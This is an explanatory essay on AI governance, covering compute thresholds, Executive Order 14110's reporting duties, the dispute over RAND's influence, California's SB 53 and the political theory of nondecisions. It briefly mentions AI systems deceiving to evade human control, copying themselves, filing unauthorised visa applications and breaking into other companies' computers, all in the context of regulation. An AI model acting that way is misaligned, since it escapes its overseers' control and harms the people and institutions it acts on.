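When Governor Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models could prove as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 imposes lighter duties, so he may have objected mainly to the heavier duties in SB 1047, or he may have changed his mind about size.

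### What a factor of ten costs

Converting FLOP to dollars takes some assumptions, because an operation has no fixed price. Clark set out his assumptions in early 2024 in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He started from Nvidia's H100, then the newest chip for training, working with low-precision eight-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheet lists nearly 4,000 trillion operations a second, but half of that comes from a shortcut that is of little use in training, which leaves about 2,000 trillion. Training runs keep chips busy only part of the time. Clark assumed 40 per cent, which gives 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 2.88 × 10¹⁸ an hour. He priced a chip at $2 an hour.

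| Step | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours (operations divided by 2.88 × 10¹⁸) | 3.47 million | 34.7 million |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $6.9 million | $69.4 million |
| Half as much again, for bugs and failed runs | $10.4 million | $104 million |

Clark repeated the calculation for the A100, the previous generation of chip, and got $119 million for 10²⁶ operations before any allowance for failures. With the same allowance, it would be about $178 million. At the prices of the time, training a model to the European threshold would therefore have cost roughly $10 million, and to the American one between $100 million and $200 million.

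These sums cover only the computing for one run, not salaries, experiments or data. Altman has said GPT-4 cost much more than $100 million to develop. A common estimate of its training compute is about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost only about $23 million at Clark's H100 prices. So a company that has spent $100 million developing a model may still have used well below 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) collected outside estimates of the training compute of some of the leading models of 2023 and 2024. By these estimates, Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4 used more than 10²⁵ operations, while Llama 3 70B, Claude 2, Falcon 180B and Qwen 72B used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. The European threshold would therefore cover two of these six models and the American threshold none. A threshold of 10²⁴ would cover all six, including Falcon, from a state-backed institute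 in Abu Dhabi, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more firms than it expected, because many had already spent over $10 million on a training run. His example was the French company Mistral, though he said he was guessing. He was right about the direction. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025, and it estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released that February, exceeded 10²⁶.

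Both thresholds were bound to cover more models over time. Heim and Koessler report that the compute behind notable models had been growing about fourfold a year, a rate at which it grows tenfold in some 20 months. The European threshold, a tenth of the American one, would therefore apply to each frontier developer less than two years sooner. For smaller developers the price of computing matters more. The number of operations that a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, so a run of 10²⁶ operations should cost around $10 million by 2031, the same as a run of 10²⁵ cost Clark's hypothetical developer in 2024. The extra tests in the Californian bills were meant to address this. When legislators added the $100 million condition to SB 1047, it was roughly equivalent to the 10²⁶ threshold, but as computing got cheaper it would have exempted more and more small developers.

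### What the unit leaves out

Once officials decide to sort models by training compute, they have to choose a threshold, define which operations count, and decide who will check the developer's arithmetic. Questions about things that training compute doesn't measure never come up in that process.

A hypothetical model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP screens 20 million job applicants a year for a bank, an airline and a chain of hospitals. Another, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, has never been used outside the laboratory. Only the second crosses any of the thresholds in the table. That may be the right result for concerns about unforeseen abilities, but it is plainly wrong for concerns about unfair hiring.

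Training-compute thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses at run time. A model is trained once but uses compute for every answer, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that for a popular model the running total can exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude. More compute at run time can also improve answers, for instance by having a model attempt a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Developers can therefore reach the same ability with a smaller training run by using more compute at run time. The "reasoning" models that OpenAI began to release in September 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, made this a normal way to build products.

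The omissions were avoidable, since European law already had a measure of reach. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform faces extra duties once it has 45 million average monthly users in the EU. A legislator who cared most about AI's effects on the public might have started with user numbers. But users are hard to count before a product exists. Developers can calculate training compute before training starts, which matters to anyone who wants safeguards in place during training.

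Some of the people who chose compute as the measure still wanted lawmakers to address other questions. Heim and Koessler write that most AI rules should have nothing to do with compute, that governments should tackle discrimination in hiring and education where the systems are used, and that copyright and privacy rules should apply to models of every size. The AI Act covers such matters in separate chapters, so in Europe the threshold narrowed only one chapter of a long law. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 are much narrower. Advocates for workers or tenants there had to find a different bill, and they had to compete with these two for legislators' time in the two sessions when frontier models got the most attention.

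### The critics, and the first filter

Sara Hooker, who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 co-authors, became the best-known critic of thresholds a year later. *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press report published by KSL, quotes her July 2024 paper, which found "no clear scientific support" for using such figures as a stand-in for risk and called the existing thresholds short-sighted. If she changed her position, the change was smaller than it looks, because she and her co-authors had disagreed about definitions in the earlier paper and recommended none.

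Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at Hugging Face, told the AP that the metric had come about in "good faith" before Biden's order but was already growing obsolete. Developers were getting more out of smaller models, he said, and a product with a very large effect on society could escape scrutiny while an experimental model received it. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to any limit on "how much math you're allowed to do" and wondered what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model above the line. Hugging Face and Horowitz, who invests in AI companies, both had a commercial interest in the outcome, as did the companies that supported thresholds.

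Gupta and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, presented data, though not all of it bears on compute thresholds. They show that a vision model with 170 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 81.7 on a test of outlining objects in pictures, while a Google model with 3 billion scored 73.4. This compares parameter counts on a narrow task, and defenders of thresholds readily accept that a small specialised model can beat a large general one. They also cite image classifiers whose accuracy rose from 81.8 to 84.4 per cent in under a year while their operations fell by 42 per cent. Those are the operations needed to classify one image, about 10 billion for the more accurate model, and not the compute used in training.

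Defenders of compute limits report figures that make a stronger case against a fixed threshold. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that, about every nine months, improvements to algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training compute. If that rate held, the gain would reach tenfold in two and a half years, and a developer in April 2026 could have achieved with 10²⁵ operations what took 10²⁶ when Biden signed his order. According to Heim and Koessler, techniques that developers apply after training can improve a model as much as a further five- to twentyfold increase in compute would.

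Defenders answer that a threshold is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute loosely predicts a model's error rate, which loosely predicts its abilities, which loosely predict its dangers. They would use compute to pick out models for a closer look, then choose safeguards based on tests of what each model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives compute the same role. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks first whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration, and does the full risk assessment only if it does. Tests of ability cannot easily replace the filter, because there is no standard way of running them, they come after the developer has paid for training, and a developer could train a model to do badly on them. The American law firm Cravath (2026) argues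 from the developers' side that a multi-part qualitative test would create too much uncertainty, though it wants legislators to choose their metric with care.

Heim and Koessler say that Hooker misdescribed the laws, and their objection has some merit for the European one, since a developer there can contest the presumption. But the filter argument justifies false alarms much better than it justifies misses. If a large model turns out to be harmless, the second stage will show this and the developer will have lost some time. A dangerous small model never reaches the second stage, which was a large part of what Hooker, Jernite and Newsom were complaining about. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. SB 1047 would have relied mainly on officials updating the threshold, which Pistillo and colleagues concede governments are slow to do.

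The case for the filter also has fewer independent supporters than the number of papers suggests. Heim wrote one of these defences with Koessler and another with Pistillo, and Anderljung and colleagues thanked him for comments in 2023. Koessler wrote another with Anderljung and commented on a draft of Pistillo's. They may all be right, but an official who consulted the literature in 2024 would have found roughly one circle of people arguing with a few critics. Heim and Koessler describe the literature as scarce.

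### Why these numbers?

Most of the reasons given for the figures came after they were set. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, defended 10²⁶ as a clear way to exclude models that tests had already shown to be incapable of critical harm. This explains why he kept the number but not where it came from, since Biden's order had contained it for more than three months before his bill appeared. The European Commission said in a December 2023 question-and-answer page that 10²⁵ captured the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, whose capabilities nobody yet understood well enough.

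The American order's clause gives no reason for choosing 10²⁶ or for setting the biological threshold a thousand times lower. Gupta and colleagues call 10²⁶ arbitrary, and it is in the sense that nobody has shown that anything happens at that point, but it was probably not chosen at random. GPT-4's training compute, estimated at 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, falls between the two general thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Anyone who wanted a round number in autumn 2023 had to choose a power of ten just below or just above the best model on the market, and so had to decide whether the threshold should cover models people were already using.

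The Americans decided not to cover existing models. Anderljung and colleagues had given a reason for such a choice when they wrote that no general model then seemed to have sufficiently dangerous abilities, but that the next generation might. The choice also suited OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, whose staff had helped write the paper and whose existing products it left out. No drafting record or drafter's account has so far shown which consideration influenced the White House, or whether its drafters consulted the paper's appendix.

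## Reporting duties for AI developers and the dispute over RAND's part in them

Nobody has shown how the figure of 10²⁶ reached Biden's order, but more is known about the origin of the reporting clauses around it. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has acknowledged helping with some of the order. People disagree about how much it helped and whether that was a problem, and this is the best documented dispute about hidden influence in AI policy.

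### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that they intended to. The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples of these tasks were helping non-experts make weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A company can't know before training whether a model will fit that definition, so the compute threshold served as an interim test.

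Companies above the threshold had to tell the Department of Commerce about current and planned training runs, and about who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy and run). They also had to describe how they protected the training runs and the weights from attack, and to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Until NIST published guidance on such tests, companies had to include any findings about the model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

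Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power, even if they trained no models themselves. The interim threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

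Section 4.2 required developers to report information, but not to pass a test or wait for permission. A company that truthfully reported that its model could help someone design a pathogen had complied with the section.

### The legal power and its limits

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Among other things, the Act lets the government demand information from companies so it can study whether American industry can meet the country's defence needs. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained how this covered AI in a rule proposed on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The bureau argued that makers of aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software already use AI models, so officials need to know which firms are building the most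 capable ones, whether the models are reliable, and whether an enemy could disable them. It justified the questions about weapons by saying that the defence industry must prepare for adversaries who use the same models.

This reasoning suits some of the questions better than others. Whether a model behaves predictably inside a missile launcher is clearly a question about defence supplies, but it is harder to describe whether a model can copy itself that way, and a company could have objected to the question on those grounds. The Act also made the answers confidential, so outsiders could not check what the companies had reported.

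The order used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for cloud companies, which rent out computing power. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring these companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model.

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified. In October, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) announced that companies had told Commerce about their red-team results, training plans and large clusters. It did not give the number of companies or any of their findings.

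The proposed rule would have replaced this single survey with quarterly reports, each covering the past quarter and plans for the next six months. A developer planning to start a large training run in September 2025 would have had to disclose it in its first-quarter report that year. A firm that dropped below the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Commerce had not published a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction the rule was based on.

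Trump returned to part of the subject on 2 June 2026, with an order on AI and cybersecurity. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* links the order to fears that other companies, including Chinese ones, would soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos. The order called for a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find and repair software flaws. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a think-tank commentary, its provisions on sharing models with the government are voluntary, and the main developers had already agreed to let Commerce test their models before release. McCarter & English's *June EO a ‘Continuation’ of White House Approach to AI, Lawyer Says* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, as saying that the administration had found it must "redo something it hastily dismantled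 in its first year". His remark overstates what the new order restored, because Biden's reports had been compulsory.

### What RAND acknowledges and what its critics claim

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had held senior posts on technology and national security in Biden's White House until June 2022. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had also worked in Biden's White House. Both men were therefore well known to the officials who would write the order.

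Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* appeared on 13 October 2023, seventeen days before Biden signed his executive order on AI. It described an email that RAND's Jeff Alstott had sent on 19 April to members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups set up by the founder of eBay. Alstott attached a detailed proposal for licensing AI developers and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesman, confirmed the email and said the proposal was not yet final.

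That email is good evidence of an attempt to influence policy out of public view, because RAND confirmed it. But it concerns a different proposal. Alstott was pressing Congress for licences, which section 4.2 did not create.

Politico's second story, published online on 15 December 2023, was about the order itself. The claim that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, comes from this story. The House science committee had written on 14 December to express concern about how NIST would carry out its tasks under the order and, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023), about how research from groups like RAND might influence that work.

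The most detailed accusation came the following year from Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). By Cruz's account, Matheny had openly acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped to draft it. A RAND spokesperson had later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both sides accept that RAND helped but disagree about how much.

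Cruz is a hostile source who only paraphrases RAND's reply, and his letter contains errors. He writes that the order let officials monitor every company that was even considering an AI model, but its thresholds exempted nearly all of them. He calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Much of the letter accuses RAND of helping the administration to censor social media. These faults are a reason to check his inferences, but RAND's admission that it gave some help doesn't depend on them.

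Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had advised the government on the order. He also wanted a list of RAND's meetings with federal employees between 1 June and 1 November 2023, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role*. He set a deadline of 27 September 2024. Neither side appears to have published any reply from RAND.

### The six recommendations

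Cruz wrote that Biden's order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" that a senior RAND official had made in testimony. The official was Alstott, who testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, 41 days before Biden signed the order. Cruz's footnote cites the testimony and the whole order but does not match any recommendation to a clause.

The table compares Alstott's *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023) with sections 4.1 to 4.4 of the order. The last column covers the voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made at the White House on 21 July 2023.

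| Alstott's recommendation | Nearest clause in the order | How close | In the July commitments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips should report them, secure them and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | 4.2(a)(ii): owners report large clusters. 4.2(c) and (d): cloud companies report or identify foreign customers | Same idea on reporting. Identity checks cover only foreigners, and owners have no duty to secure clusters | No |
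| 2. Developers should guard models against theft, perhaps those above 10²⁶ operations | 4.2(a)(i): developers report how they protect models. 4.2(b): threshold of 10²⁶ | Same subject and same figure, but a duty to report and none to protect | Yes: companies promised to protect unreleased weights |
| 3. Independent assessors should examine frontier models before, during and after training, and unsafe models could be held back | 4.2(a)(i)(C): developers report their red-team results | Same subject only | In part: companies promised internal and external testing before release |
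| 4. Companies and agencies should have a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | None. 4.3(a)(v) sets up a board that advises on AI in critical infrastructure, including incident response | No real match | In part: companies promised to share information about risks, without any legal protection |
| 5. Sellers of synthetic genes and gene-making machines should check who their customers are | 4.4(b): a framework that encourages screening, including of customers | Same idea, but voluntary for sellers | No |
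| 6. Sellers should screen genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for danger | 4.4(b): criteria for finding dangerous sequences, and shared methods of screening | Same idea, voluntary and with no length given | No |

Cruz's claim of "all six" is therefore too strong. The order adopts much of the two recommendations on gene synthesis and part of the one on clusters. On theft and independent assessment, it requires reporting where the recommendations called for safeguards. Sections 4.1 to 4.4, in which Cruz says RAND was most involved, contain no safe harbour.

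No sentence of the testimony reappears in those sections. The closest wording is on gene screening, where both texts list three qualities but have none in common. Alstott wanted a mechanism that was "universal, secure, and continuously updated", and the order called for mechanisms that were "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". The only striking match is the figure 10²⁶, which had probably been circulating among specialists since the summer. The cluster figures differ. At the speed Clark used for Nvidia's H100 chip, the order's capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second comes to about 50,000 chips, five times Alstott's number.

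The match on gene synthesis is also weaker evidence than it looks. The clause directs officials to draw on existing government guidance, so they did not need RAND to suggest that sellers of synthetic genes should screen orders.

The red-team clause more closely resembles the July commitments. The companies had agreed to test for help with biological and other weapons, hacking ability, what models could do with tools, and self-replication. The order's interim list covers the same subjects in the same sequence. It omits the last item in the companies' list, societal risks such as bias and discrimination, although the order's general definition of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs. The companies had worked out those commitments with White House officials, and the public record doesn't show who proposed which item.

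RAND could still have drafted much of section 4.2, even though the text differs from its own testimony. Alstott was testifying to Congress, which can create new legal duties, whereas anyone drafting for a president has to work within existing powers. Someone who wanted developers to guard their weights, but had only the Defense Production Act to work with, might well have written a clause requiring developers to report how they do so. The dates are also ambiguous. The White House had said in July that it was preparing an order, so by September Alstott may have known what the drafts contained and recommended to Congress what officials had already chosen.

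### Staff whom outsiders pay or supply

The dispute about RAND is part of a wider argument about who staffs AI policy in Washington. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of technology fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places them in government offices and think tanks. By October 2023, Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy funding. The three senators leading on AI for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was then planning a licensing bill, had one who came directly from OpenAI.

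Lazzaro (2023) summarised the story for Fortune four days later and wrote of Open Philanthropy "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" overstates the secrecy of the fellowships, since Horizon listed its fellows and their posts on its website. But a constituent who met one of these staff members would have had no obvious way to know who paid their salary.

Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks that officials consult. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, to be spent as Matheny saw fit. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which Matheny had founded, received $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. The U.S. Senate's record of Alstott's hearing, *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023), lists three witnesses: Alstott, CSET's executive director Dewey Murdick,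 and Gregory Allen, who directed another think tank's AI centre. At least two of them therefore worked for organisations with large Open Philanthropy grants. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that it reinforced a fear he already had.

Drawing on records released under the Freedom of Information Act, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (17 April 2026) reports that Matheny, while serving in the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help develop AI policy. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Buchanan helped design the limits on exports of advanced chips to China and later became the White House's special adviser on AI.

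The records show a personal connection more clearly than a financial one. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month. Matheny had left the White House more than a year before Biden signed the order. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had complied with all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledges that his ties to CSET do not mean its donors dictated his views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

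Industry money has reached government in similar ways. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an article for the privacy group EPIC, describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salary of a man then working in the White House science office, who later became its chief of staff. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. The office was working on discrimination by algorithms, which critics of the safety advocates say deserves more attention, so in this case outside money was supporting staff in an office on the other side of the argument.

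### Capture or ordinary help

Critics have two objections, and the evidence for one is better than for the other. The first is about fairness. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows come from. Neither man's argument requires proof that a fellow changed a bill. Cruz raised a similar and sound point about the agencies in 2024. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he noted that agencies need not report borrowed staff to the government's personnel office, so outsiders cannot count them.

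The second objection is that the network served the leading AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few firms could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench them. The network did have financial ties to these companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Matheny became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in the same month that Alstott testified. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules on frontier models would fall hardest on companies with vast resources and so help smaller rivals.

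The companies also disagreed with one another. Altman supported licences, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed them because they looked like "picking winners". Raji's argument is weak when applied to the order itself, because section 4.2 gave the big companies very little protection from competition, if any. A quarterly report cost almost nothing compared with a $100 million training run, and a start-up that could not afford the training run owed no report.

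RAND's defence starts with its established role in government research. Matheny (2023) told a Senate committee on 8 March 2023 that RAND managed four federally funded research centres, which do studies for government departments under long-term contracts. Officials routinely ask such bodies for analysis and draft language. Congress passed the law that lets departments borrow staff, and administrations of both parties have used it. Hiday said that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions, and he rejected the idea that work on catastrophic risks would distract officials from present harms. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, argued that government offices need technical staff partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them, and said he would like his own programme to become unnecessary.

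This establishes that the practice was common and lawful, but not whether RAND was advising as the government's contractor or as a privately funded grantee with its own view about catastrophe. Matheny controlled both kinds of money in 2023. RAND could answer much of the criticism by publishing its drafts and stating which budget paid for the work on them. Until it does, it is fair to say that RAND supplied drafting help, but not that it wrote the order.

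### From training plans to incidents

After Trump revoked the order, states took up the idea of reporting but required different things. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unlike the order, the law does not require companies to give notice of planned training runs or report their computing clusters.

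The law defines such an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model counts only if it undermines the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The model that filed 20 visa applications with the State Department would probably not have met either test. New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and will create an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Legislators in Illinois have introduced similar bills.

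Advocates' part in the Californian law is much easier to see than RAND's part in the federal order. California's legislature records the organisations that formally sponsor a bill, and SB 53's sponsors included the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill publicly before it passed. The list of sponsors doesn't show who suggested which clause, but researchers don't need a leaked email to learn that the groups were involved.

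There is weaker evidence that companies have influenced policy in the opposite direction. In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that tracks corporate influence on government, points out that this came shortly after Altman and OpenAI had written in favour of overriding state rules. It also describes Altman's dinners at Mar-a-Lago and his $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund. This sequence suggests influence, but Trump had other reasons to dislike state regulation, and several other companies also wanted state rules overridden. To meet the standard that critics apply to RAND, the case would need an admission by OpenAI or an official that the company helped write the order.

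The break-ins have since led the federal government back to reporting requirements, and Trump's Super Intelligence Force announced a reporting duty in October 2026. The Force is supposed to work within existing law, so its lawyers, like Biden's in 2023, will have to find a statute that lets the government compel developers to report. The Defense Production Act is an obvious candidate. The reasoning that Commerce published in September 2024 would need little rewriting, since an agent that breaks into other companies' computers is easier to call a defence matter than a model that might one day copy itself.

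## Nondecisions: how issues are kept from being decided

Questions about training compute and reporting reached officials who could act on them. Critics of AI policy say other questions never did, such as whether employers may let software dismiss people or what armies may do with AI. That complaint is easy to make about anything governments haven't done, and political scientists spent much of the 1960s and 1970s arguing about what it would take to prove it.

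### From a situation to an act

E. E. Schattschneider, who coined the phrase "mobilisation of bias", argued in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that every political organisation encourages some conflicts and suppresses others, so that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." In a legislature whose two parties disagree about taxes, for example, each party's leaders will gladly schedule a debate on taxes, but neither party's leaders will schedule one on a question that splits their own members. That question can stay off the agenda even if it matters a great deal to voters and nobody has conspired to exclude it.

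In 1963, Bachrach and Baratz built on this idea to define nondecision-making as what happens when a community's values, rules, power relations and means of force "effectively prevent certain grievances from developing into full-fledged issues which call for decisions". They distinguished this from deciding not to act. A council that debates a limit on quarry dust and rejects it has made a decision, which Dahl's method can count.

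Their 1970 book on anti-poverty policy in Baltimore, *Power and Poverty*, redefines a nondecision as any decision that suppresses or defeats a "latent or manifest challenge" to the decision-maker's values or interests. *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (Wolfinger, 1971) quotes this definition in order to attack it. In 1963 the word had described a situation, but the new definition made it something a person does, which a researcher has a better chance of finding.

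The book lists four ways to keep an issue from being decided. The most direct is force, as when police and vigilantes in the American South beat or jailed civil rights workers before their demands could reach a council. People can also use threats and rewards, such as warning someone that they could lose their job, or co-opting a troublesome leader with a seat on a body that decides nothing. Third, they can invoke an existing norm or procedure, for example by calling the demand unpatriotic, ruling it out of order or sending it to a committee for study. Finally, they can change the rules, for example by requiring 5,000 signatures on a petition that used to need 100.

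Jordan-Zachery's encyclopedia entry *Nondecision-Making* gives two reasons an issue may stay off an agenda: it threatens somebody, or there is no room for it. Only the first has much to do with power. A council that can hear forty items a year leaves out thousands, most of them for lack of time rather than because an opponent blocked them.

### Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) is the best-known attempt to study something that failed to happen. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, had equally dirty air and similar populations, but East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949 and Gary did nothing until 1962. Crenson wanted to explain the 13-year gap.

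The textbook chapter *Power and the policy process* (2023) summarises Crenson's answer. U.S. Steel dominated Gary, which also had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it passed its law. Crenson concluded that activists and politicians in Gary expected the company to react badly and therefore kept the issue off the agenda. The company itself did very little. One activist told Crenson that its executives would agree the pollution was terrible and then never do anything either way. The activist thought the campaigners would have got further if there had been a fight.

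Because the two cities differed in two respects, comparing them could not show which difference mattered, so Crenson also used interviews with political leaders in 51 American cities. He found that air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. He inferred that a reputation for power can keep an issue from being raised even if whoever holds it does nothing, and that those who lose out may never appear in politics. He called the result "politically enforced neglect".

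The larger sample helps, but the direction of causation is uncertain. Leaders who had watched their council ignore the smoke for ten years might have concluded that industry ran the city, so the neglect could have produced industry's reputation for power. Gary's inaction may also have a less sinister explanation. Because the city had one big employer, more families depended on it, and some may have preferred secure wages to cleaner air. *Power and the policy process* claims more than Crenson's evidence supports. It argues that people would rather not be poisoned, so the residents' inaction presumably came from manipulation or indoctrination. But a steelworker could know the smoke was harming him and still keep quiet for fear of losing his job.

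That fear had some basis in the region. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018) quotes a man named Weigand on the obstacles to his work there around the end of the 1960s. He said that sometimes a company only had to telephone a councillor or city hall and mention that "we could move this operation" for pollution policies to go unenforced. His account concerns enforcement in a later period, so it cannot explain Gary's delay, and he was speaking in general terms. But he was describing threats that companies actually made, whereas in Crenson's account of Gary the expectation of a bad reaction was enough.

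### The case against the concept

Wolfinger argued that research on nondecisions was impracticable because the idea rested on unrealistic assumptions about politics, the data it required were hard or impossible to get, and the data researchers could get would not show who had power.

Wolfinger had observed Mayor Lee of New Haven closely, and he thought that Dahl's critics had misread the city. By his account, the Citizens Action Commission, to which Lee supposedly deferred, had a somewhat tarnished reputation by the early 1960s as the mayor's tool. He made a similar point about a small town that Bachrach and Baratz had used as an example in 1963, where school officials kept their grievances to themselves. He noted that the book their example came from also describes a club whose members pushed the village board into action because the board feared they would run candidates against it.

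His most damaging objection was to the second definition. If a nondecision is any decision that thwarts a challenge, he wrote, then a decision-maker seems to commit one "every time he wins". He found that the Baltimore study counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. It even included a business association's support for racial integration, on the ground that this widened the gap between middle-class and militant Black residents and so weakened the militants. If conservative and liberal appointments both count as suppression, no appointment could be evidence against the theory.

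Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept confused covert control, in which somebody deliberately suppresses an issue, with bias in the rules, which may be unintended and may even hurt the powerful. One of Wolfinger's examples shows how the powerful can be hurt. Most of the businessmen a researcher had identified as Seattle's "power structure" favoured a right-to-work law, which would have stopped unions from making membership a condition of employment, but they were afraid to say so in public, and the proposal lost. Debnam added that studying nondecisions requires nothing that the ordinary study of decisions cannot provide.

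Both articles reflect a simpler worry. There are countless things a town does not do, and a researcher who calls one of them suppressed may only be reporting what he wanted the town to do.

Bachrach and Baratz had anticipated part of this criticism. They granted in 1963 that a nondecision is invisible, but argued that an observer can detect a latent issue and the values and rules that bear on it, and so can study how those values and rules affect the issue. They answered the objection that this requires mind-reading by arguing that courts routinely infer intent from conduct. They later accepted that the critics' doubts about evidence were largely fair, and they intended the Baltimore study to address those doubts. Wolfinger was unimpressed by the study, partly because Bachrach and Baratz had surveyed the city's residents but made almost no use of the results.

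Frederick Frey gave a more practical reply to Wolfinger in the same journal. He suggested looking for places where people say they value something, get much less of it than others do, and still don't try to change this. That narrows an endless list of possible nondecisions to a manageable one. Comparing similar places, as Crenson did, narrows it further, because when an issue comes up in one place, that shows it could have come up in the other. Even Debnam called Crenson's study ingenious and agreed that deliberate inaction is a matter of power, but he complained that the 51 cities had become little more than statistical artefacts.

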